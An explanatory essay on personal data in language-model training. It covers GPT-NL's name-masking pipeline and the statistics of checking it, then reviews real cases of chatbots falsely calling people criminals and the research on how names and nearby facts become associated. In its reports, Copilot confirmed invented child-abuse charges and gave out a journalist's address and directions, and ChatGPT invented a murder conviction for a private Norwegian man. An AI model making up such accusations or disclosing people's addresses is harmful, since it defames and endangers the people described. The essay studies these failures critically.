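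In July 2025 members of the publishers' trade body NDP Nieuwsmedia agreed to supply articles from more than 30 national and regional titles, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). The news agency ANP, which had referred to the Apeldoorn driver only as "Karst T.", also joined. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) list 26 billion parameters for the model and about 1.8 trillion tokens for its pretraining.

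Van Oort and colleagues report that the publishers and some other partners supplied about 25 billion Dutch tokens, and that the project's public corpus has another 36 billion. Licensed text makes up about two-fifths of the Dutch material. The full collection, including English text and computer code, is roughly 550 billion tokens, and the model went through it more than three times on average. The team repeats collections it considers risky fewer times than the others, which should limit how often the model sees any personal details left in them.

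The publishers negotiated protections for themselves: payment, the option to take part in a Content Board that advises on the model's future, and an agreement that the developers will take technical steps to stop people extracting their articles. They can also withdraw, though this proved harder than planned. TNO's *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026) explains that the team can't retrain the model every time a supplier leaves. The team will either keep the supplier's content out of the model's answers or continue paying until a new version is ready.

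Tarrowby would have no seat on the Content Board and no licence to withdraw. If a newspaper took his name out of its archive after training, the developers could not retrain the model for him either. Apart from his legal rights, his protection would depend on how well the software had removed his name before training.

### How the software masks names

Every collection passes through automatic stages that standardise the characters, check the language and remove poor-quality text, then mask personal details, filter toxic language and remove near-copies. *System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Roncea and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage and its settings.

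For masking, GPT-NL uses a commercial tool from Private AI, which it runs on its own servers so that the text doesn't leave them. The tool can detect names, postal and email addresses, phone numbers, passport numbers, bank accounts and organisations. In the sample settings, it first replaces each item with a label for its type, such as "name" or "phone number". The team's own software then replaces every label with an invented Dutch or British substitute. The team added this step because the fast version of the tool, which runs on graphics processors, can produce only labels.

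A brochure from Private AI shows both kinds of output. A customer called Martha McEwan writes to her insurer about a truck that hit her parked car. In the labelled version, markers replace her name, phone number, policy number, and the date and place. In the other version, the letter comes from "Philip Harnock", who parked at a different place on a different day. Both versions keep the detail that the truck hit the car from behind.

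This is pseudonymisation, because the events remain and someone who knows the events might still recognise the people. If it worked on the church roof story, Tarrowby, the churchwarden and the reporter would all get invented names, leaving no real name near the theft for a model to associate with it. That goes further than German newspapers, which usually print the reporter's full name next to the shortened name of a murderer.

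Invented names keep the text natural and make any real name that the software misses harder to spot. But a randomly chosen Dutch name may well belong to a real person. If the software changes Tarrowby to "Jan de Vries", the text could seem to accuse any of the many Dutch men with that name. The Daily Express lost a libel case to Harold Newstead for a similar reason, although its report was true of another man with the same name. Replacing names with a label such as "name" could not cause this error.

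The order of the stages also matters. The software removes near-copies within each collection but not between collections. If two publishers' archives count as separate collections and both contain the same ANP story, both copies could stay in the corpus, each with a different invented name for the thief. That might weaken any link between the crime and a particular name.

Masking also removes facts. If the software changes the name of a bank in a story about its collapse, the model may learn that a different bank failed. The team has a reason to accept such losses, because it wants a model that can explain the documents it is given without needing to know much about the world. Van Oort and colleagues suggest using the model with retrieval, but retrieval can also bring back the names that masking removed.

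### Who counts as a public figure

De Oliveira Filho and colleagues say that GPT-NL's software removes or anonymises the details of "non-public individuals". It checks for public figures by default, and the team can supply lists of people whose names should stay.

A newspaper editor decides whether a person's name belongs in a particular story. In Germany, that decision can depend on whether a celebrity's alleged crime is related to their position. A list applies one decision to every story about a person, so a famous actor's name would stay in an article about his politics and in one about his arrest for shoplifting. A list must also be updated to protect someone who was well known twenty years ago and has since returned to private life.

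The project took facts from the public database Wikidata rather than text from Wikipedia, because Wikipedia's licence might have forced the project to release its model on the same terms. Software converts each fact into a simple Dutch sentence, and a language model then rewrites it to sound more natural. For this data, the team applies its stricter rule of keeping only people who have a Wikipedia page.

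This rule is easy to apply to millions of entries, and it would leave Tarrowby out. But someone can have a Wikipedia page because of a single crime, and Wikidata can record what a person was convicted of. The page shows that volunteers once considered the person notable, but it doesn't show that the public still needs to know about the conviction.

GPT-NL still trains on personal data because it keeps the names of public figures. Politicians and actors have privacy rights too, so the project needs a legal basis, just as OpenAI would. The headline of CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026) quotes a description of GPT-NL as the only language model that complies with the GDPR. Masking and licences give the project a stronger case than a developer who copies the open web would have, but they don't settle whether its use of the remaining names is lawful.

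### What a check of 100 documents can show

Van Oort and colleagues checked 100 documents from the public corpus and found no missed personal details, but the miss rate could still be almost 3 in 100. The chance of finding no misses in a random sample of 100 is (1 − *p*)^100, where *p* is the share of documents in which the software misses something. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.95%, the usual 95% upper limit. At that rate, about 22,000 of the more than 750,000 Dutch court rulings in the corpus would still contain something the software should have removed. The true rate may be much lower, but even a 1% rate would produce a sample with no misses more than a third of the time. To rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence, the team would need to check about 3,000 documents and find no misses.

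The limit holds only if the team chose the documents at random and the checkers noticed every error. It also applies to all documents, including those with nothing to mask. If only 40 of the 100 had contained personal details, the upper limit for documents like those would be about 7%. The check is also weak evidence about the newspaper archives, which aren't in the public corpus. Newspapers are full of names, so the software has more chances to fail on them than on descriptions of archaeological finds, for example.

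Masking software can perform very differently on unfamiliar text. OpenAI reports that its Privacy Filter finds 98% of personal details on a standard benchmark. In another test, on a specialised kind of text, its F1 score was 54% before the developers trained it on some examples and 96% afterwards. A good result on council minutes or judgments therefore doesn't guarantee one on crime reports. Jesse van Oort, who led the data collection, says in TNO's *Time setter story* (2026) that data never comes out completely clean.

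### What the finished model has shown

Early results are more about GPT-NL's usefulness than about privacy. In February 2026 the team reported that GPT-NL summarised text better than older models such as GPT-3 (2020). The team uses EuroEval, a common set of tests for European languages, and corrects for tests that don't suit Dutch well.

GPT-NL 1.0 started as a beta with a small group of organisations, and TNO planned a wider release for the second half of 2026. In one trial, the model answers residents' questions through Gem, a chatbot that Dutch municipalities share. The organisation running that trial expected to report results after the summer, according to Security Delta's *GPT-NL*. Other trials compare how well GPT-NL and existing models write clear government letters and classify forensic evidence.

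The Dutch national library, KB, has tested the model with retrieval on material more than 140 years old. Using material that old avoids copyright problems, but nobody in the documents is still alive. TNO's *GPT‑NL* lists a trial at the newspaper publisher DPG Media under November 2026. The trial looks at whether the model can help journalists while preserving their standards and independence.

None of these trials directly tests whether masking protects people. A useful test would ask the model about people whose names the software had removed and people whose names it had kept, then count the true details and false accusations in its answers. A low number of accusations could still be due to the choice of sources or the later training, so to measure the effect of masking, the team would also need a second model trained on the same text with the names left in. Researchers have run comparisons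 of this kind on a smaller scale.

### What other corpora remove

Most open corpora do much less about names. FineWeb, Hugging Face's large collection of filtered web pages, replaces email addresses and public IP addresses. Its developers left phone numbers alone because simple patterns flagged too many other numbers. The first version of Dolma, from the institute that makes the Olmo models, masks email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers, and drops any page that contains more than five of them. The training text for Apertus, a Swiss model released in 2025, masks email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers.

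| Corpus or model | Contact details and numbers | Names of private people |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Masks email and public internet addresses | Keeps them |
| Dolma, first version | Masks email addresses, internet addresses and phone numbers, or drops the page | Keeps them |
| Apertus | Masks email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers | Keeps them |
| GPT-NL | Masks these and other identifiers | Masks them |

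The reason is mainly practical. An email address has a fixed form, so a simple pattern can find it quickly in billions of pages. A name can also be an ordinary word, as with the German witness called Wiese, so software has to check the surrounding text. The Dolma team decided that tools that do this were too slow for a corpus of its size. GPT-NL runs its masking on graphics processors, which is more feasible for half a trillion tokens than for the whole of Common Crawl.

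These filters would not help Tarrowby. His local paper doesn't print his email address, and he is harmed by having his name next to the theft. The filters might remove the newsroom's phone number from a page but leave everything about the church roof.

Common Corpus, a collection of about 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text, contains less news from recent years. Its developers screen it for personal details, and the age of much of the text also protects the people named in it. Van Oort and colleagues note that most of its Dutch content is about 140 years old. The GPT-NL team still ran its own masking on the parts it reused.

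The Apertus developers took two other steps that could affect news stories. They applied publishers' recent robots.txt files to older crawls, so a newspaper that now blocks AI crawlers could also keep its earlier pages out of the corpus. This deals with part of the problem of stored copies, though the publisher makes the choice, not the people in the stories. They also skipped some tokens when adjusting the model during training, which makes it harder for the model to reproduce long passages word for word, though it might still learn from a report who stole the lead.

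Large commercial developers publish less detail about their data. According to Fortune, OpenAI said in December 2024 that it didn't "actively seek out personal information" for training and that it filtered out websites that collect large amounts of it. It also said it trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people. In its 2024 paper on Llama 3, Meta described filters that remove websites likely to contain a lot of personal information.

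Filtering out whole websites works well for directories that sell people's addresses. It works less well for a local newspaper, where personal information is spread across thousands of ordinary stories. A developer could remove every address directory and still train on the report about Edmund Tarrowby. The developer would then have to rely on the model to refuse when someone asks what he did.

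## Two men whom chatbots falsely called criminals

Tarrowby did steal the lead, but chatbots have also accused people of crimes they did not commit. In the summer of 2024, Microsoft's chatbot Copilot described Martin Bernklau, a journalist in the German town of Tübingen, as a child abuser, though he had only written about other people's crimes. That same summer, ChatGPT described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, as the murderer of two of his sons. The two false accusations probably arose in different ways, which affects whether protecting names in the source text could have prevented them.

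### What Copilot's answers claimed about Martin Bernklau

Bernklau covered trials at the Tübingen court for newspapers for decades and also wrote a culture blog. He typed his name and home town into Copilot to see how his articles were doing online. He read out some of the answers in a report by the public broadcaster SWR, transcribed by alugha. One described a 54-year-old man named Martin Bernklau who was charged with abusing children and wards. Another described him as a 37-year-old drug addict from Rastatt who had a criminal record, had escaped and had taken a hostage. Copilot also described him as an undertaker who exploited grieving women, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

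When Bernklau asked whether this was true, Copilot confirmed it and added that it was unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past had a family. The answers included his real address and telephone number. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot would even give directions to his home. A stranger who believed the accusations would have known where to find him.

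Bernklau recognised the crimes. "They were all court cases I wrote about," he says in *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals* (Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick, 2024).

### What Microsoft and the authorities did

Bernklau wrote to the public prosecutor in Tübingen and to the region's data protection officer. Neither replied for weeks, so he went to the press. The prosecutor declined to bring charges, reasoning that there was no crime because no real person had made the accusations. Bavaria's data protection office contacted Microsoft and the false claims disappeared, but three days later Copilot was producing them again.

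Microsoft referred SWR to its terms of use, which disclaim liability for Copilot's answers. The company did not respond when Bernklau's lawyer demanded that it stop. By late September 2024, however, it had given Copilot a prepared reply explaining the earlier mistake and stating that Bernklau was innocent. By November, Bernklau said, Copilot and ChatGPT had blocked his name altogether.

A block like this works, but it also prevents anyone from asking about his journalism. OpenAI has said that it can't filter out only the false information about someone, according to heise online, so its filter has to block everything about them. A newspaper would correct the false sentence and leave the rest of the article alone.

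Bernklau's lawyer warned him that a lawsuit could take years, cost a lot and achieve nothing. Ibrahim (2026), in *AI chatbot falsely accuses journalist of crimes*, reports that Bernklau "initially failed" when he sought legal action, and mentions no later success.

He might have better prospects today. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements about companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not rely on the legal protections for search engines and hosting services (LG München I (2026)). A Hamburg court had already held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for a false public statement about a German association, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

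The law isn't settled, though. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explains that a Berlin court took a different view in a trademark case, where users would arguably have been expected to click through to the sources. These rulings are also civil, so they don't solve the prosecutor's problem that a criminal case needs a human offender.

### Did the error come from training or from a search?

The usual explanation is that the model linked Bernklau's name to the crimes because his byline appeared beside them so often. The computer scientist Simon Thorne gives this explanation in Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) and concludes that a permanent fix would mean removing Bernklau's byline from the articles.

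The explanation may be right, but it assumes that Bernklau's articles were in the training data. Microsoft and OpenAI had not published their training corpora, so Thorne could say only that the articles "must presumably have been included". He also leaves out the possibility that Copilot could have found one of Bernklau's court reports through a web search while answering Bernklau's question, and that the model could have summarised it wrongly. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that tested the same product when Microsoft still called it Bing Chat, describes it as a combination of the language model GPT-4 and the Bing search engine, which collects search results and summarises them.

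The answers are weak evidence that the chatbot used a search. Bernklau can't have been both 54 and 37, so each answer seems to have taken its details from a different case. A model is more likely to keep the details of one obscure case together if it can retrieve the article than if it relies on training. In the Swiss experiments with anonymised judgments, models did much better when they could retrieve the right news stories. But even without a search, a model can repeat a memorised passage or make up a plausible age.

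"A 54-year-old man" from a named district is also how a German newspaper introduces a defendant whose name it is withholding. If Copilot was working from such a report, it may have added the name the user had typed, which was also the name at the top of the page. In that case, the paper's decision to protect the defendant would have made it easier to confuse him with the reporter. Testing this would require comparing the original articles with Copilot's answers.

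Later tests of Copilot can't settle the matter, because the web had changed by then and the best source on Bernklau was a story about the mistake. When The Decoder asked who Bernklau was, Copilot correctly described the false accusations, drawing on SWR's report. It also cited some odd sources, including videos about the Nuremberg trials and of a footballer singing the national anthem. Only the fourth video was by Bernklau. This shows that Copilot's citations were a poor guide to where its answers came from.

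The return of the claims after three days is also weak evidence of whether the error came from training or retrieval, because a filter that stopped working or blocked only certain wordings would have let them return in either case. To find the source, Microsoft would need to check which pages Copilot retrieved for the original question, then ask the same model the same question with search switched off.

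### What ChatGPT's answer claimed about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

Holmen had never been a public figure or written about crime. In August 2024 he asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" It replied with a short, confident biography of a man convicted of killing two of his sons. The *Complaint* (2025) that the Austrian privacy group noyb filed on his behalf reproduces the answer and explains which parts were true.

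| Detail in the answer | True or invented? |
|---|---|
| He is Norwegian and has a home in Trondheim | True that he is Norwegian, and Trondheim is his home town |
| He had three sons | True |
| Two of the boys were 7 and 10 | The age gap was roughly right |
| Two sons were found dead in a pond in December 2020 | Invented |
| A court convicted him of murdering them and trying to murder the third | Invented; nobody has ever accused him of a crime |
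| He received a sentence of 21 years | Invented |
| The case shocked the country and received wide coverage | Invented |

The true details make the answer more frightening because they would let someone who knew the family recognise it. Holmen told the BBC that some people think there is no smoke without fire, and that he was most afraid that someone could read the answer and believe it.

They are also hard to explain. A page about the family may have been in the training corpus, or ChatGPT may have used information from earlier in the chat. According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother, and received "multiple different stories that were all incorrect". noyb accepts that these searches could have influenced the answer. It says that ChatGPT's memory feature was off, but that feature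 carries information between chats, so turning it off would not stop the model from using earlier messages in the same chat.

Luck may also have played a part. Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities, so a model guessing a Norwegian's home town will sometimes choose it. ChatGPT also produced several false stories in one day, which gave it several chances to get something right. Still, the city, the three sons and the age gap would be a lot to guess correctly at once.

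The full chat might settle this, but noyb published only a screenshot of one answer. noyb said the false claims could be reproduced in other accounts but shared no evidence. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* describes a failed attempt to reproduce them with ChatGPT and four other chatbots. That attempt came months later and didn't include the earlier messages, so it doesn't show that the original answer was a one-off.

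The most important finding for corpus curators is that noyb searched newspaper archives and found no link between Holmen's name and any murder. Unlike Bernklau's, his name seems never to have appeared alongside the crime. A model that had learned the patterns of Norwegian names and murder reports could have put his name in a murder story even if its training data never linked the two. But an archive search can miss things, and a training corpus contains much more than newspapers.

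### The complaint about accuracy

The GDPR's accuracy principle, Article 5(1)(d), requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. They must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, that OpenAI had broken this rule.

noyb's argument is short. The answer was personal data about Holmen, it was false, and OpenAI should have taken reasonable steps to prevent that. The argument doesn't depend on the disputed question of whether a language model itself contains personal data, because an answer that names Holmen is about him wherever it came from. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the answer and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him, to restrict the use of his data while it investigated, and to impose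 a fine. Fines for breaking the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply when he first complained. It later told the BBC that it was still reviewing the case. It said the answer came from a version of ChatGPT that had since gained web search, which it said improves accuracy. noyb concedes that search may make the same answer less likely. OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and attributes inaccurate answers about people to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning". People in Europe can ask for corrections or deletions through its privacy page.

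noyb treats the warning as an admission that OpenAI can't meet the accuracy principle. That goes a little far, since the rule requires reasonable steps rather than perfection, and a warning may be one of them. But the warning does very little for Holmen. It tells the person asking to check the answer, while the harm falls on the person described, who usually won't know that anyone has asked.

It is less clear what OpenAI should do to correct the model. noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that companies can't simply hide false information from users while still processing it internally. That makes sense if the model has memorised a falsehood, but if ChatGPT made up the murders while answering, there may be no stored claim to erase. Fine-tuning the model to give Holmen's true biography would mean training it on facts about his children, which seems at odds with protecting his privacy. It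 would be better for the model to answer that it has no reliable information about him, just as an editor who knew nothing about Holmen would not print his biography.

In the complaint, noyb also argued that Norway should handle the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office usually takes the lead, and OpenAI has an office in Dublin. noyb said this office mostly did sales and had no real control over the model. The argument doesn't seem to have worked. noyb's record of the case lists Ireland's Data Protection Commission as the lead authority by 30 June 2025, and has no later entry. The case was still pending in November 2026, twenty months after noyb filed the complaint. An earlier noyb complaint about inaccurate answers from ChatGPT also went to Ireland, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as pending too. The Irish regulator has therefore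 not yet said whether the accuracy principle requires anything more than OpenAI already does.

### A whistleblower and an informant

If the usual explanation is right, Bernklau's case is an example of role confusion. The same error occurred in an Australian case the year before, and there is less doubt about where it came from.

Brian Hood exposed a bribery scandal at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, and the Supreme Court of Victoria commended his courage (University of Technology Sydney (UTS), 2024). After he became mayor of Hepburn Shire, north-west of Melbourne, members of the public told him that ChatGPT described him as one of the guilty parties (The Star's *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023)). In one version, he went to prison.

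In early 2023, ChatGPT generally answered without searching the web, so this mistake most likely came from its training. The model seems to have connected Hood with the scandal but gotten his role in it wrong.

In April 2023 Hood prepared to sue OpenAI for defamation, in what would have been the first case of its kind. He gave up the following February. His lawyer described the outcome as a settlement in which OpenAI agreed to remove the incorrect content (Panichi, 2024, *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case*). Hood told The Courier that cost was a huge factor, since he couldn't afford to spend tens of thousands of dollars (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*). No court ruled on whether OpenAI was responsible.

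A current American lawsuit suggests that adding search has not ended such mistakes. James Keene, a former FBI operative, went into prison to win the confidence of a suspected serial killer, as told in the television series *Black Bird*. He alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews described him as serving life for the murders of three women. One answer cited Wikipedia, though he says the article contained no such claim. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a similar answer appeared in June 2026, long after he had told Google about the problem. If he is right, the software may have attributed to him the sentence of the man he informed on. A judge let part of the case go ahead in September 2026, but the allegations are still unproven.

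### People with the wrong name

Other false accusations come from confusing people with similar names. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in July 2023 because Bing's search summaries mixed him up with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had been convicted of seditious conspiracy. Battle, who represented himself, complained that searches on Bing and Copilot conflated him with "a convicted terrorist", according to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Maryland. The court sent the dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold, and Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports no result.

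Battle alleges in his complaint that the mistake occurred in summaries of search results, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Faces Defamation Lawsuit in Maryland* (2023). An ordinary results page can also list two men with almost the same name, but its separate links give readers a chance to tell them apart. Readers lose that chance when a summary combines the facts about both men.

Ashley MacIsaac, a well-known fiddler from Cape Breton, Canada, sued Google for $1.5 million in February 2026. He said an AI Overview had falsely described him as listed on the national sex offender registry and convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm (Winnipeg Free Press, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026). Google's software most likely combined his biography with the record of another man called MacIsaac, a common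 surname in that part of Canada. No court tested this, because he ended the lawsuit on 29 July 2026 (Powless, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*, 2026).

### Could withholding names have prevented these errors?

Bernklau's newspapers were probably already withholding the defendants' names, as the German press code recommends, but the trouble came from his own name. Leaving out the byline would have removed it, but readers would then not know who was responsible for the report. A corpus curator could instead remove the byline from the training data, and readers of the newspaper would still see it. The Graz news corpus stores bylines in their own column, so a developer could drop that column without changing the articles' text. GPT-NL's software would go further and replace Bernklau's name wherever it appeared. Neither step would help if Copilot had found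 the articles through a live search. In that case, the search software would need to make clear in the model's input that Bernklau wrote the report and was not its subject.

Newspapers had good reason to name Hood, because he had done something admirable. Masking his name in the training corpus might well have prevented ChatGPT's mistake, since the model would have had no link between him and the scandal to get wrong, though a masking tool that spares public figures might have kept his name in after he became mayor. Masking would also have removed the true account, which was the best evidence of his honesty. That is a poor way to protect him, though he might still have preferred obscurity to a false claim that he had been sentenced to prison.

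For namesake errors, it matters more whether the newspaper withheld the real offender's name. If another MacIsaac had committed the crimes and the papers had called him only "a 45-year-old man", Google's software would have had no convicted MacIsaac to confuse with the fiddler. Newsroom rules can therefore protect people who share a name with an offender, although editors adopted them mainly to protect the offender and his family. Masking names in the training corpus would have helped less, because a public-figure exception would keep the famous fiddler's name and Google's search could still find the other man's record.

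Withholding the name would not have worked for Battle, because even a German editor could justify naming a man convicted of conspiring against the state. More detail would help here, just as the bigamist's occupation and address might have kept readers from confusing him with the other Harold Newstead. A middle name, an age and a photograph can help software tell two people apart, but only if it checks them.

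Holmen's case is the hardest to prevent by editing text. If noyb's search was thorough, no newspaper had printed his name beside a murder, so there was nothing for an editor to withhold or a developer to mask. Removing pages about his family might have kept the true details out of ChatGPT's answer and made it less convincing, but the answer could still have called him a murderer. ChatGPT would not have given the answer at all if it had declined to describe people it had little information about. Researchers have run experiments to study why models sometimes decline and sometimes invent a life story.

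### What the reports can't tell us

These cases show that chatbots can make such mistakes, but not how often they do. The AI Incident Database, the best-known public list of AI failures, doesn't help establish the frequency. Its *Incident 770* records Bernklau's case from three press reports, at least two of which relied on SWR. Software classified the case as "false or misleading information", a category that covers both role confusion and pure invention. The entry has no field for whether the error came from training or retrieval.

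Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many times people asked chatbots about a named person and got a harmless answer, and nobody reports harmless answers. Many harmful answers go unreported too. Bernklau and Holmen found the accusations because they looked themselves up. If a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant and chooses someone else without explaining why, the applicant will never know there was anything to report. Someone with a real conviction may also be reluctant to complain publicly that a chatbot has added a false one.

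Court cases are an even narrower sample. Haynes Boone, an American law firm, counts only a handful of reported cases alleging defamation by AI, most of them settled or still under way. Hood's experience suggests one reason there are so few. He had been wronged and had a public position, but he still couldn't afford to continue.

Bernklau's case is also weak evidence that court reporters run a special risk. Heise online suggests that judges, lawyers and other journalists could have the same problem, which is reasonable because their names appear near crimes too. But thousands of reporters have bylines on crime stories, and we can't tell from this case how many of them a chatbot has accused. The usual explanation would look much stronger if there were hundreds, but if Bernklau is the only one, a byline near a crime is rarely enough by itself to cause a false accusation.

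Choosing the questions in advance would give better evidence. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* describes such a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news. Researchers could instead ask chatbots about a random sample of court reporters and an equal number of sports reporters, and count the false accusations in each group. The sample would have to be large. If a chatbot falsely accused one court reporter in 1,000, a study that asked once about each of 300 court reporters would find no false accusations about three-quarters of the time.

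The sample would have to exclude people already in the news, because the publicity has changed what chatbots can find. Since noyb's complaint, news sites around the world have printed Holmen's name beside the deaths of two boys to explain that the chatbot's story is false. A filter that removed every name mentioned near a crime would delete those corrections too.

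## What experiments show about names and nearby facts

The usual explanation for Copilot's false accusations against Martin Bernklau is that his byline repeatedly appeared near descriptions of crimes. Outside researchers can't test this on Copilot without its training corpus, but they can test parts of it on models whose training text is public or that they train themselves. Their experiments make the explanation plausible, but none shows that this proximity causes a model to make false criminal claims about someone.

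### Measuring how closely a name goes with crime

Co-occurrence is the appearance of two items, such as a name and a crime, in the same stretch of text. A raw count can mislead, because a name that appears everywhere will also appear near crimes. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often two items appear together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / ( *p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*) ) ]

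If each stretch of text is one news story, *p*(*x*) is the share of stories that contain the name, *p*(*y*) is the share that report a crime, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that do both. A PMI of 0 means the name and a crime report appear together exactly as often as chance predicts. Each extra point doubles that frequency, so a PMI of 3 means they appear together eight times as often as chance predicts.

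Suppose the reporter who covered Tarrowby's case is called Hester Marlby. Her paper's archive holds 100,000 stories, of which 10,000 report crimes. Her full name appears in 500 of the crime stories and in 125 others, on subjects such as flower shows. Her PMI with crime is log₂ [0.005 / (0.00625 × 0.1)], which is 3. Each defendant she covers appears in three stories, all about a crime, so Tarrowby's PMI with crime is log₂ [0.00003 / (0.00003 × 0.1)], or about 3.3.

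| Full name | Stories | Crime stories | PMI with crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hester Marlby, reporter | 625 | 500 | 3.0 |
| Edmund Tarrowby, if the paper names him | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |
| Edmund Tarrowby, if the paper prints "Edmund T." | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

By PMI, the thief is slightly more closely tied to crime than the reporter, even though the reporter's name appears beside crimes 167 times as often. PMI measures how exclusive a connection is, but the number of chances a model has to learn it depends on how often the name and the crime appear together.

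The gap is wider for a particular crime. If 20 stories mention stolen lead, and Tarrowby appears in three of them and Marlby in ten, his PMI with stolen lead is about 12.3 and hers is about 6.3. As long as the paper prints his name, the PMI is higher for the right person.

Now suppose the paper had followed German practice and used initials for every defendant. With one defendant in each story, Marlby's 500 crime stories would have contained 1,000 full names under the old rule, half of them hers. Under the new rule they contain 500, and all of them are hers. (A real German report would often name the judge and the lawyers too, and they would then share her position.)

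The new rule leaves Marlby's own PMI at 3, because her name is as close to crime as before. It only removes the better candidates, which could affect a question that starts from the crime, such as who stole the lead. It might not affect a question that starts from her name, as Bernklau's question started from his. For such a question, hiding the defendants' full names would matter only if those names had helped the model learn which position in a court report belongs to the accused.

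This is an inference from counting. Researchers do not seem to have trained models on two versions of the same court reports, one naming the defendants and the other giving only their initials.

### Names and email addresses

There is good evidence that models link things that appear together often and close to each other. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested five models with between 125 million and 20 billion parameters. Their training text was public, so the researchers could count how often things appeared together in it. The text included more than 600,000 emails from the energy company Enron. The researchers extracted 3,294 names with matching email addresses, gave each model only the name, and checked the first address it produced.

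When the prompt was "the email address of [name] is", the largest model got one address right. When the prompt imitated the header of a forwarded email, it got 109 right, or 3.31%. In 40 of those cases, the prompt and answer matched the training text word for word, so the model may just have been repeating memorized text. Phone numbers were harder, with at most 0.81% correct.

Accuracy rose with the number of co-occurrences and fell with the number of characters between the two items. The pattern was clearer in a second test on 31,161 general facts, such as which country a town is in. Accuracy in that test rose by roughly the same amount each time the count doubled, and levelled off somewhere between 100 and 1,000 co-occurrences. If the same rule held for names and crimes, Marlby's 500 stories would put her about seven doublings ahead of Tarrowby's three, which is a real advantage but far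 less than 167 times the effect.

Distance probably matters for bylines too. A byline usually sits directly under the headline, which in a court report usually mentions the crime. "Man admits stealing lead from church" and "By Hester Marlby" may be only a few characters apart, while Tarrowby's name might not appear until the second paragraph.

Shao and colleagues observed these patterns in existing models and did not change the training text, so other differences between the pairs could explain part of the result. For instance, many email addresses contain the owner's name, which makes them easier to guess. The models are also small and old by current standards.

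The bigger limitation for Bernklau's case is that the study counts only true links. The largest model produced an address for 3,234 of the 3,294 names, and about 97% of those addresses were wrong. The study records the wrong addresses as misses and doesn't report whose they were. If many belonged to someone else in the same email, that would be the email version of role confusion.

### Learning that words go together without learning the fact

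A model could learn that "Marlby" goes with "theft" without learning how she was involved. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, tested this difference with invented facts that no model could have seen. They made up 20 countries, gave each a capital city, and made each city famous for an animal. For example, the capital of Andoria is Copperton, which is famous for its lion.

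They then wrote two training texts. One stated each fact directly in ten different wordings, and the other required the model to infer it. For example, a passage might state that one city is red, another green and a third blue, and then that the capital of the country is green. The right city appears near the country no more often than the wrong ones do in these passages, so the model can't learn the answer from co-occurrence alone.

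To see what the models had learned, the researchers used two ratios. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right city by that of a random one:

*p*("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*("Northbridge" | "The capital city of Andoria is")

The negation ratio divides the probability of the right city after the true sentence by its probability after the opposite:

*p*("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is") / *p*("Copperton" | "The capital city of Andoria is not")

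A model that has learned the fact should score well above 1 on both ratios. Models trained on the direct statements had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1, meaning "Copperton" was about as probable after "is not" as after "is". These models could answer a simple question perfectly but did badly when they had to use the fact in another way. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

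| Task | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect passages |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the answer from a list | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the city, given the animal | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Compare two cities' animals | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Name the animal of a country's capital | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A 70-billion-parameter version trained on direct statements did no better on the last task, at 35.0%, so making the model larger did not solve the problem.

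If names and crimes work the same way, a model that has learned only the co-occurrence would assign Marlby's name about the same probability in "did not steal the lead" as in "stole the lead". That would readily explain role confusion. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned finished models on a tiny set of facts about places, which differs from pretraining. They suggest that models may learn common facts well in pretraining because the corpus expresses them in so many ways. Bylines have almost no such variety. The same formula appears above hundreds of unrelated stories, without explicitly stating what the named person did.

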